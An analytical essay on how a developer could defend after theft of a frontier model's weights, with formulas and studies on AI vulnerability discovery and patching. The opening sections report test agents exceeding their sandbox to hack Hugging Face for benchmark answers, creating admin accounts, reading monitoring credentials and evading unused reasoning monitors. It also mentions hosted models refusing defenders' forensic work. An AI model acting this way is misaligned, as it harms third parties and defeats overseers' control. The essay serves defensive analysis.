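In July 2026, a leading developer's unreleased model, running without the usual safeguards, attacked Hugging Face, which at first could not tell what model it was. Nobody had stolen the model's weights, but the incident is the closest public example of what the victims of an attack with stolen weights might face.

OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the test behind the attack on July 21. It said the models had been running with reduced refusals for hacking requests and without the filters used in its products, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents were taking the ExploitGym test and went looking for the answers on Hugging Face. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

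According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the internet on July 8 and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on July 11. In under 13 hours, they went from a single process there to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). By July 13, they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

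Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that a language model sorting the company's security alerts helped connect the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company fixed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines and started replacing passwords and keys.

According to Fortune, Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable refused much of the work when the security team tried to find out what the agents had done. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and used it to work out the order of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

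GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job even though it had scored well below the leading American models in CAISI's hacking tests. But reconstructing an attack from complete logs is easier than stopping one in progress. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which lets defenders use more of its models' hacking skills. A developer whose weights had been stolen wouldn't be held back by its own model's filters, because it could switch them off for its security team.

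OpenAI was slower to notice. A security alert on July 19 led its staff to the agents, eight days after they had first run commands at Hugging Face. On July 20 the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

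OpenAI had received earlier warnings, including a June 27 alert that led its responders to an ExploitGym run that was misusing internal systems. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later estimated that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

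Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could shut the agents down. By July 23 it had locked down the weights of the model family involved, and on July 25 it stopped all remaining use of the main model. It could have done neither if the agents had been running on a stolen copy. Investigators would also have had no OpenAI server name to find, and Hugging Face might still not know which model had attacked it.

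The comparison with a theft has limits. The attack ran on OpenAI's own hardware, and the agents responsible for most of it used far more computing power than a thief with a few servers could. The agents' purpose was also unusually narrow. Of the ExploitGym tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents refused to join in when they saw what the others were doing. A thief could train the model not to refuse, choose more damaging targets and take more care to stay hidden.

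The agents' attack on OpenAI itself is also a poor guide, because the agents started inside the company's network. By July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A thief running a stolen copy elsewhere would first have to break in again, unless the original break-in was still going on. Hugging Face never had the model that attacked it, so that incident can't show how well a developer would do when it has the same model as the attacker.

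### What the developer keeps, and how it could lose that too

A developer whose weights are stolen keeps its other advantages. The most useful one for finding flaws is probably its private source code. A thief who has never seen the developer's internal software has almost no chance of pointing the stolen model at the right code, however well the model recognizes flaws. The developer can also give its own model network diagrams, settings and explanations from the engineers who know why the system is built the way it is.

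The advantage isn't absolute, because a model can probe a running system from outside. OpenAI concluded from the July incident that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. An intruder can also take the code, as the agents did with Hugging Face's four repositories. The stolen weights could even contain some of the knowledge. Banerjee points out that if a developer has trained a model on internal documents, a thief may be able to get trade secrets by asking the model. A thief could presumably get descriptions of the developer's security the same way.

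The developer also has the authority to change its systems. It can cut connections, rebuild machines and fix flaws that a thief could only exploit. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using to exchange messages.

The agents had created those 22 accounts, which also shows how an intruder can acquire the same authority. At Hugging Face, agents changed a private code repository and proposed a change to the company's software that never went live. An intruder who keeps such access after taking the weights could undo fixes or add new flaws, so the developer has to remove the intruder before it can rely on its repairs.

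Logs remain useful after a theft because attacks on the developer's own machines still leave traces in them, wherever the attacking model runs. But logs are only as trustworthy as the systems that collect them. According to Axios, the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder might use such credentials to learn what the sensors record or to interfere with them, depending on what access the credentials give. Keeping a second set of logs on a separate system would make this harder.

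A thief can't copy the developer's chips, but someone with administrator access might be able to use them. That would get around the hardware limits described above, at least until somebody noticed the extra load. Using the developer's chips would also let the developer monitor some of the thief's activity again, so a careful thief with enough hardware would probably avoid it.

The developer's next model may be its most important remaining advantage. A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief trains it further, while the developer keeps improving its own. If the developer kept up AISI's estimated pace, a doubling of hacking ability every 4.7 months, and the thief added nothing, the ratio between the two models after t months would be

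G(t) = 2^(t / 4.7)

This gives a ratio of about 2.4 after six months and 5.9 after a year. The ratio is based on AISI's measure of ability, and nobody knows how much security a given lead would provide. It starts at one only if the thief took the developer's strongest model, since a thief with an older model would be behind from the first day.

An intruder who stays in the network could take the newer model as well. Developers save many versions of a model during training and have to keep track of all of them. On July 29, six days after locking down the weights of the model family behind the incident, OpenAI found and shut down another version that was still in use. Nobody had stolen it, but a thief would look for overlooked versions like this.

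Responding to a break-in can also delay the next model. After July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. A developer that reacted to a theft the same way would be safer from a second one, but its lead over the stolen copy would grow more slowly.

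Finally, the developer keeps what its model has already found. The flaws it has fixed stay fixed, but the list of unfixed flaws is dangerous because an intruder who takes it doesn't need the model to find them. Something similar happened at OpenAI on July 19, when agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the earlier work. If a developer stores its list of unfixed flaws where the person who copied the weights can read it, the thief gets the list as well as the model.

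## Whether attacker and defender find the same flaws with the same model

A developer can make a stolen list of flaws worthless by fixing everything on it. The thief then has to search for new flaws with the stolen copy, while the developer searches with the same model. The two sides can still find different flaws, because a language model usually picks among likely word fragments partly at random, so two scans of the same code can follow different leads. Each side will find some flaws that the other misses, and those found only by the attacker are dangerous because the developer doesn't know to fix them.

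### A formula for two searchers

A simple formula shows which flaws are most likely to end up with the attacker alone. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a real theft. Call one complete scan of a piece of code a pass, and suppose that each pass finds a particular flaw with probability q. If the defender makes n passes, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is (1 − q)^n. If the attacker makes m passes, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − q)^m. Multiplying the two gives

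P(only the attacker finds it) = (1 − q)^n × (1 − (1 − q)^m)

The result depends on how hard the flaw is to find and on how the two sides' efforts compare:

| Chance per pass (q) | 4 passes each | Defender 40, attacker 4 | Defender 4, attacker 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.9% | under 0.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 2.6% | 31.8% |

When attacker and defender each make four passes with the same model, the main risk is from flaws of medium difficulty, which the attacker may find and the defender may miss. Easier flaws pose relatively little risk because the defender almost always finds them too, as do very hard ones because neither side is likely to find them.

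If the attacker and defender make the same number of passes (n = m), the chance that only the attacker finds a given flaw is s(1 − s), where s = (1 − q)^n. This is largest when s is one half, so it never exceeds 25%, however hard the flaw is to find. The maximum falls to about 3.5% if the defender makes ten times as many passes as the attacker, and rises to about 72% if the attacker makes ten times as many as the defender.

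These ceilings apply to a single flaw, but an attacker may need only one of many. If a system has ten independent flaws with q = 0.1 and each side makes four passes, the attacker has a 92% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender makes 40 passes and the attacker still makes four, that chance falls to 5%.

Suppose that before the theft the attacker's own model found a flaw in 2% of passes, while the developer's found it in 10%. With four passes each, the formula gives a 5.1% chance that only the attacker would find the flaw and a 31.7% chance that only the developer would. After the theft, when both use the developer's model, each chance is 22.6%. The thief is then more than four times as likely as before to find a flaw that the developer misses.

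How many more passes the developer can run than the thief depends on how much computing the thief has. OpenAI would need about 5% of its computing to match a thief who used all of Horinger, the large Huawei data center, so ten times that effort would take nearly half of its computing. A tenfold lead over a criminal group with three servers would take only 30 similar servers.

The formula assumes that passes are independent, so one miss doesn't make the next more likely. It also assumes that both sides use the same harness on the same code, which gives them the same q, and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it. This last assumption is often untrue in practice. A thief without the developer's source code would have a lower q, so the formula probably overstates the danger for private systems.

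A related result shows how much searching near-certainty would take. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but their mathematics applies to code too. If there are N flaws, each round of testing finds any remaining one with a chance of at least ε, and fixes stay in place, then

P(some flaw remains after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t

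For 100 flaws with ε = 0.1, about 76 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none is left. With ε = 0.01, it takes about 760. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed set of flaws, and AI developers change their code constantly. If new flaws keep arriving, the defender can find each of them eventually and still never reach a point when none is left.

### When more searching helps the attacker

Long before any model could do this work, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. (Both were at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.) They considered a system with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two sets are unrelated, the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

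S = A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker gets 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker gets 25, and if each finds 90, the number falls back to 9. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. It helps the defender later, because the defender has found nearly all the flaws and few are left for the attacker to find alone.

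The peak of 25 out of 100 is the same as the 25% ceiling in the two-searcher formula, because both calculations give s(1 − s) when each side finds a share 1 − s of the flaws. But Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort, while repeated passes bring diminishing returns.

A theft raises only A, the number of flaws the attacker finds, so it hurts the defender at every level of effort. If the defender finds 60 of the 100 flaws and the attacker's total goes from 20 to 60, the expected number of zero-days goes from 8 to 24. The scaling argument applies after the theft, when both sides have the same model and have to decide how long to run it. A developer that stops at low coverage may be in the range where more searching by both sides favors the thief.

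The assumption that the two sets are unrelated is probably wrong when both sides run the same model. Suppose that a model finds half of the 100 flaws 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With one pass each, both sides find 50 flaws on average. If their finds were unrelated, the attacker would have 25 to itself. But both sides mostly find the same easy flaws. Only 9% of the flaws in either half end up with the attacker alone, so the attacker gets 9. In general, with one pass each,

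average chance that only the attacker finds a flaw = q̄(1 − q̄) − Var(q)

where q̄ is the average of q over all the flaws and Var(q) measures how much q varies between them. The more sharply a model divides flaws into easy and hard ones, the more the two sides' finds coincide.

Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that the flaws found by highly optimized tools might overlap more than those found by people who each work in their own way, which would favor the defender. They added that data on how much automated tools' findings overlap would help settle the question. Researchers have since collected such data, although for other purposes.

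### How often a model repeats its own findings

The most direct evidence comes from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* by Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), who work at the investment firm Georgian. The study had many models scan the same code twice, testing 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that ran it. The code was about 150 files from a real program that passes requests on to language models. Its flaws weren't public, so no model could have memorized them from a vulnerability database. Each model rechecked its own findings, then a different model reviewed them. New findings counted only if a demonstration worked. Together, the 48 scans found 265 security flaws.

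We can treat one scan as the defender's and the other as the attacker's. This gives both sides the same model, the same harness and one pass each:

| Model | First scan | Second scan | In both | Only in first | Only in second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 45 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 31 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 19 | 38 |
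| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0 | 4 |

If the developer had run the first scan with Claude Opus 5 and a thief had run the second, the thief would have had 38 confirmed flaws that the developer did not know about. If they had swapped scans, the thief would have had 19.

Galea Curmi and Wilde measure agreement as the share of flaws found in either scan that were found in both. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83 and was close to one half for most models. If agreement is one half and both scans find the same number of flaws, about a third of what the attacker finds is new to the defender. Gemma-4-31B, a small model, had the highest agreement, but it found so few flaws that they were probably just the easy ones.

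A single pass is a poor defense, though, and a developer would surely run more. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeated passes add. They had ten small or cheap models each make four passes looking for 95 CVEs in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl. The models got the vulnerable files but no description of the flaws. A stronger model judged whether each report described the right flaw. On average, one pass found 68% of the flaws the same model found in four.

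Four passes found 12 to 20 more of the 95 CVEs than one pass did, depending on the model. If the defender had made one of those passes and the attacker the other three, only the attacker would have found those 12 to 20. If the defender had made three and the attacker one, the number should be smaller, since later passes usually find fewer new flaws, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

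All of the researchers worked for or with AISLE, whose AI system had originally found these CVEs, so they had a commercial interest in seeing cheap models do well. The list also included only flaws that an AI system had already found, so the models would probably have found a smaller share of a more representative list.

The data from HoF-Bench can also test the formula's simplest form, in which every flaw has the same q. For one pass to find 68% of what four find, q would have to be about 0.67. Of the flaws a model found at least once in four passes, it would then find about 21% in every pass. The actual figure was 38%, so some flaws must be much easier to find than others, at least for particular models.

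Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance of success depends on the strength of the AI model and the difficulty of the flaw. Even with both taken into account, repeated passes gave more similar results than independent trials would. One likely reason is that an AI model can be unusually good or bad at a particular flaw. An attacker and defender running the same model share these strengths and weaknesses, so the flaws they find should overlap more than if they ran two equally strong but different models.

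### Harder flaws and larger targets

In small, simple programs, attacker and defender would find nearly the same flaws. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each. They compared the results with 44 findings from a scanner sold by their employer, Snyk. When a configuration found one of these reference flaws at least once, it usually found it in all five scans (134 of 158 cases). The other reports were much less consistent. Of 161, 80 appeared in only one scan and 22 appeared in all five.

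Snyk used its own product as the reference, so it's hard to tell whether the unstable reports were real flaws. The product scores 100% by definition, and any real flaw that it misses but the model finds counts as an extra report by the model. Tal and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe one extra report that appeared in all 25 model scans of an application and was probably a real flaw. In a different application, all 25 scans reported a database flaw that didn't exist, as the function only printed its input. A finding that appears in every scan can therefore still be wrong. A developer that runs more passes to find flaws before a thief does also needs people or a model to weed out the false alarms.

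The Windows kernel, the core of Microsoft's operating system, is a much harder target. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents twelve kernel components without the source code. The agents had a debugger and a disassembler, which translates machine code into readable instructions. They got no hint of where to look, and a finding counted only if it crashed a fresh copy of Windows.

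GPT-6 Sol was the most successful model. The researchers ran it eleven times across all twelve components, with different sets of analysis tools. They counted a finding as a zero-day if it still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the agents had studied. The eleven runs produced 324 such findings, but only 125 were distinct, so the average defect turned up in fewer than three runs. Some of the variation comes from the different tools, so runs with the same tools would probably agree more.

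If that rate is typical, flaws like these fall in the most dangerous range under the two-searcher formula. When attacker and defender each make four passes, there is an 18% to 25% chance that only the attacker finds a given flaw with a q between 0.1 and 0.3. The repeat runs also found 76 defects that none of seven models had found in the study's main comparison, and 58 of these appeared in only one run. A developer that had run the model ten times could therefore expect a thief's next run to find something new.

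In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol could write three million tokens per component. It found 51 distinct flaws with the first million, 22 with the second and 43 with the third, while Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1. A strong model may keep finding flaws long after a weaker one has run out, which makes it harder for a defender to leave little for the attacker to find.

Microsoft's fixes also provide a partial list of the flaws that the models in the kernel study could have found. Microsoft released fixes for 228 flaws in these components during the nine months, and the seven models together had found 58 of them, or about a quarter. GPT-6 Sol alone had found 37. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, a quarter is well below the halfway point, so a further increase in effort on both sides would still favor the attacker. But each model made only one attempt on a fixed budget, and Microsoft, which has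 the source code, could search much longer.

An OpenAI grant supported the University of Illinois study, and an OpenAI model both graded the findings and ranked first. The grading left little room for bias, because every accepted finding had to cause a real crash, and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same verdicts as the OpenAI model in tests with known answers.

The chance of finding a flaw also varies widely within a small set. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the files containing six flaws that Anthropic had credited, or had probably credited, to Mythos Preview. In three attempts at each, the model found the FreeBSD flaw three times, one FFmpeg flaw twice and the other four never. All eight of AISLE's small models had also spotted the FreeBSD flaw. Three misses are only weak evidence that GPT-5.5 can't find the other four, because a model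 that finds a flaw half the time will miss it three times in a row one time in eight.

### Other models and the value of a good harness

A thief can use other models alongside the stolen copy, and different models often find different flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best model found 160 of the 265 flaws over two scans, and 38 flaws were each found by only one of the 24 models. In the Windows study, the seven models' zero-day findings covered 70 distinct defects, only 16 of which were found by more than one model. For 77 of the 110 findings behind those defects, another model had examined the same function without reporting a flaw in it.

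An attacker would probably find more flaws that the developer had missed by using a different, equally strong model than by using the developer's own. In HoF-Bench, one pass each from four leading models found 68 CVEs on average, while four passes of the best single model found 65. That gain is small, and three of the four models were weaker than the best one. Thieves rarely have a choice between equally strong models, because a stolen model is valuable precisely when they have nothing else as good. They could still run public models alongside it at little extra cost.

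The developer should also scan its code with several models. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes spread over three cheap models found 70 CVEs for $66, while four passes of the strongest model found 65 for $128. A developer that uses only its own model leaves more flaws for a thief who uses several. Using more models does not help with flaws that every model misses.

The harness could also separate the two sides, since a thief may have a worse one. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested this with four models. They started with a minimal prompt that asked for security flaws and little else. They then used a detailed prompt and added a map of the program, showing which functions call each other and where outside input enters. The last column gives the results with the detailed prompt but no map:

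| Model | Flaws with minimal prompt | With detailed prompt and map | Change | With detailed prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0% | 86.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | +20% | 91.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 42.0 | +38% | 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 25.5 | +96% | 21.0 |

The figures are averages over two scans. Weighting the flaws by severity gives the same pattern, with gains ranging from 86% for Gemma to 2% for GPT-5.5. The weak models needed the help, while the strongest apparently worked out most of what it needed from the code. The map helped only Gemma, and the other three models did better with the detailed prompt alone.

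GPT-5.5 found 80 flaws with the crudest prompt, against 86.5 with a good one, so a thief who stole a frontier model but built a poor harness might miss less than 10% of the flaws a good harness would find. With a weaker model, the same thief would miss a much larger share. This also weakens Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model, at least for strong models. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one codebase, one frontier model and two scans of each kind, and results for the same model sometimes changed by a third between scans.

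The Windows study found that tools can greatly affect how many flaws a strong model finds. Without the disassembler, GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer flaws. With the disassembler but without symbols (the names the original programmers gave to functions and data), it found 37% fewer. The two studies are compatible because the map in the first only rearranged information already in the source code, while removing the disassembler or symbols in the second took information away.

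So the developer's better prompts may not protect it much, but its private code and documentation probably do. Suppose the missing information cuts the thief's q from 0.1 to 0.06, roughly the effect of removing symbols. If each side makes four passes, the chance that only the thief finds the flaw drops from 22.6% to 14.4%. The thief would still find some flaws the developer misses, and it would have no such handicap with open-source software, because everyone can read the same code.

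### Duplicate reports

Before AI, two people seemed unlikely to find the same flaw. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender discovered a flaw, an attacker was unlikely to have found it too, so searching for flaws did little to reduce the attackers' supply. Garfinkel and Dafoe write that a 2017 RAND study of how long zero-days stay secret supported this view but did not settle it.

In 2026, however, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's leading maintainers, wrote in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) that the kernel's developers were getting the same report from different groups within the few days it takes to merge a fix. He was replying to Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who had seen independent groups using language models report the same flaw during the embargo, the period in which a project keeps a flaw secret while it prepares a fix.

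In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that maybe a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once, and described the invalid reports as "all invalid in their own ways". Snyk's results were similar in that the reference flaws kept recurring while many of the other reports appeared only once.

The kernel project responded by changing its instructions for reporting *security bugs*. It now tells people to treat any flaw they found with AI help as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at about the same time, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, drew attention to the change when he released a test version of Linux 7.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI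 Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes him blaming "different people finding the same things with the same tools".

ROI AI (2026), a company that had been reporting flaws, disagreed, saying it had seen little evidence of duplicates. It had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or a duplicate. If a third of all flaws were reported exactly twice, which is one reading of Samba's figure, one report in four would be a repeat, and a dozen reports would include no repeats only about 3% of the time. But the project may not have checked all the reports yet, and a company with its own harness may find less common flaws. The message also came from a sales address, so the company may have had a commercial reason to defend AI-generated reports. The accounts of several maintainers from different projects, who gain nothing by exaggerating,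 are stronger evidence than one company's experience with a dozen reports.

But the rate of duplicates depends on how many people are looking, so a high rate doesn't mean that any two of them find mostly the same flaws. If 20 people scanned Samba independently and each had only a 4% chance of finding and reporting a given flaw, about a third of the reported flaws would still come in more than once. Any two of those people, such as a developer and a thief, would find very few of the same flaws.

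The maintainers' counts may also miss some overlap, because once a flaw is fixed quickly, a second person has no chance to report it. The counts also include people using different models, so they don't measure how often two users of the same model would find the same flaws. For widely used software, the duplicates are mildly good news after a theft, because so many people are searching that someone else may report a flaw the thief found and the developer missed. Outsiders can't do this for a developer's internal systems, because they don't have the code.

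## Fixing flaws before the attacker uses them

Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people who run the software install a fix. The two-searcher formula assumes the defender fixes each flaw before the attacker can use it. In practice a fix takes weeks or months, and a thief with a stolen copy of the model can find the same flaw in the meantime. Flaws the defender has found but not yet fixed therefore become targets too.

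### From discovery to an installed fix

Fixing a flaw usually takes five stages. A model identifies a possible flaw, someone confirms that it is real, and the finder tells the software's maintainers. The maintainers write and publish a patch, and users install it.

Anthropic's scans of open-source software have found flaws faster than people can review and patch them. By May 22, 2026, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Review is slow because Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because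 they needed more time to write patches.

Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out flaws that maintainers hadn't yet patched, so the typical wait was probably longer.

Until the patch comes out, a thief can find the same flaw by scanning the same code with the stolen model. The thief can also skip most of the confirmation work. Somebody has to check each of a defender's reports, because false alarms waste maintainers' time, but a thief can let the model try every suspected flaw on a test copy of the software and keep whatever works. Once the patch is public, the thief no longer needs to search, because the patch shows where the flaw was. The thief can still use the flaw against any machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

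Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeated scans give a rough estimate of how many of a defender's unfixed flaws a thief would find. With most models, each of two scans found about two thirds of the flaws the other found. If the same held for open-source software in general, a thief who scanned each project once would rediscover about two thirds of the defender's unfixed flaws. But those scans covered only one codebase. A defender who has scanned many times will also have more hard-to-find flaws on its list, and a single scan would rediscover fewer of those.

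### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck has tracked it since it opened in May. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he counted 27 fixed flaws in June. He estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through all its findings at its pace until then. The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

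| | June | September 8 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked fixed | 27 | 202 | 217 |

Of the 5,083 flaws Anthropic had reported by November, 217 were marked fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports in eight weeks, while fixes in the ledger rose by only 15.

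The ledger makes repairs look slower than they are. In September it showed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. By late November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

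Many of the reported flaws may also be minor or not real. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Curl got 45 reports. Of the 34 it had assessed by early November, it had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet decided on nine. The confirmation rate is much higher for candidates that outside reviewers check first. The reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of 6,376, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The models also overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

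Even by the more favorable count, confirmed patches rose only from 421 to 629 in about three months, or roughly 70 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than five years to patch the remaining 4,458.

Organizations that can change their own code fix flaws much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this is because these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though many were probably small. After a theft, a developer could therefore clear the backlog in its own code fairly quickly, but it would still depend on other people to fix the open-source software it uses.

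Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will generally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, down from 90, and other flaws after 45 days. Anthropic reasons that a flaw found with one model is increasingly likely to be found with another, so flaws no longer stay secret for 90 days. A theft would strengthen this argument, because the thief could use the stolen model to find the flaw on the first day. But publishing an unfixed flaw also reveals it to every attacker who doesn't have the stolen model. The shorter deadlines help only if they make maintainers patch faster, and Anthropic says it will include a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can.

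### Why a patch also informs attackers

A patch usually changes a few lines of code. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see which lines changed and work out what was wrong with them. Attackers can then use the flaw against everyone who hasn't updated.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this delay. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything public up to that version's release day. They told the model to look for fixes users didn't have yet, then let it work without intervening.

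GLM-5.3 picked out the security fixes and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The attack worked against all six Firefox versions current between September 17 and October 26, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours.

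The patches alone weren't enough to get the model out of Firefox's sandbox. It also had to find a flaw that nobody had published, and it found the same one in every run. Mozilla fixed that flaw on October 27. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a stolen frontier model would add little against targets like Firefox, but it would matter more against harder ones. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, and from 8 of 18 Firefox patches. (An "N-day" is a flaw that is already public.) With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also build exploits, but fewer.

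Bagnall, the Samba developer, concludes that everyone who ships the same code should release a fix at the same time. Otherwise, the first to publish exposes the others' users. Even with a simultaneous release, users would remain exposed until they installed the fix.

Installing fixes quickly can't stop every attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 23% of the flaws known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they became public. For many of the rest, users have some time. The median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, now recommends patching within three days if attackers are already using a flaw and it is either high-impact or exposed to the internet.

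### How much time a theft costs

Attackers eventually get models as good as today's best, with or without a theft, because other developers catch up and some of them publish their weights. The cost of a theft to defenders can therefore be expressed as a length of time. It runs from the day the attacker can use the stolen copy to the day an equally capable model would have reached that attacker anyway:

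T = max(0, L − a)

The lag, L, is the time between the release of the developer's model and the arrival of an equally capable one that the attacker can get. The time from the model's release until the stolen copy starts running is a. If the thief has the model running before its release, a is negative and the loss is longer than the lag.

The best public estimates of L come from open-weight models. On December 3, the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same overall score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind at release, so three months is a reasonable round figure for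 L.

The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, matches the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for the models of early summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

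This table gives the loss in months for both lags, using 6.5 for cybersecurity. The last two columns show how much of the lost time is still ahead if the developer discovers the theft two months after the copy starts running:

| Stolen copy starts running | Loss, 3-month lag | Loss, 6.5-month lag | Still ahead, 3-month lag | Still ahead, 6.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before release | 5 | 8.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
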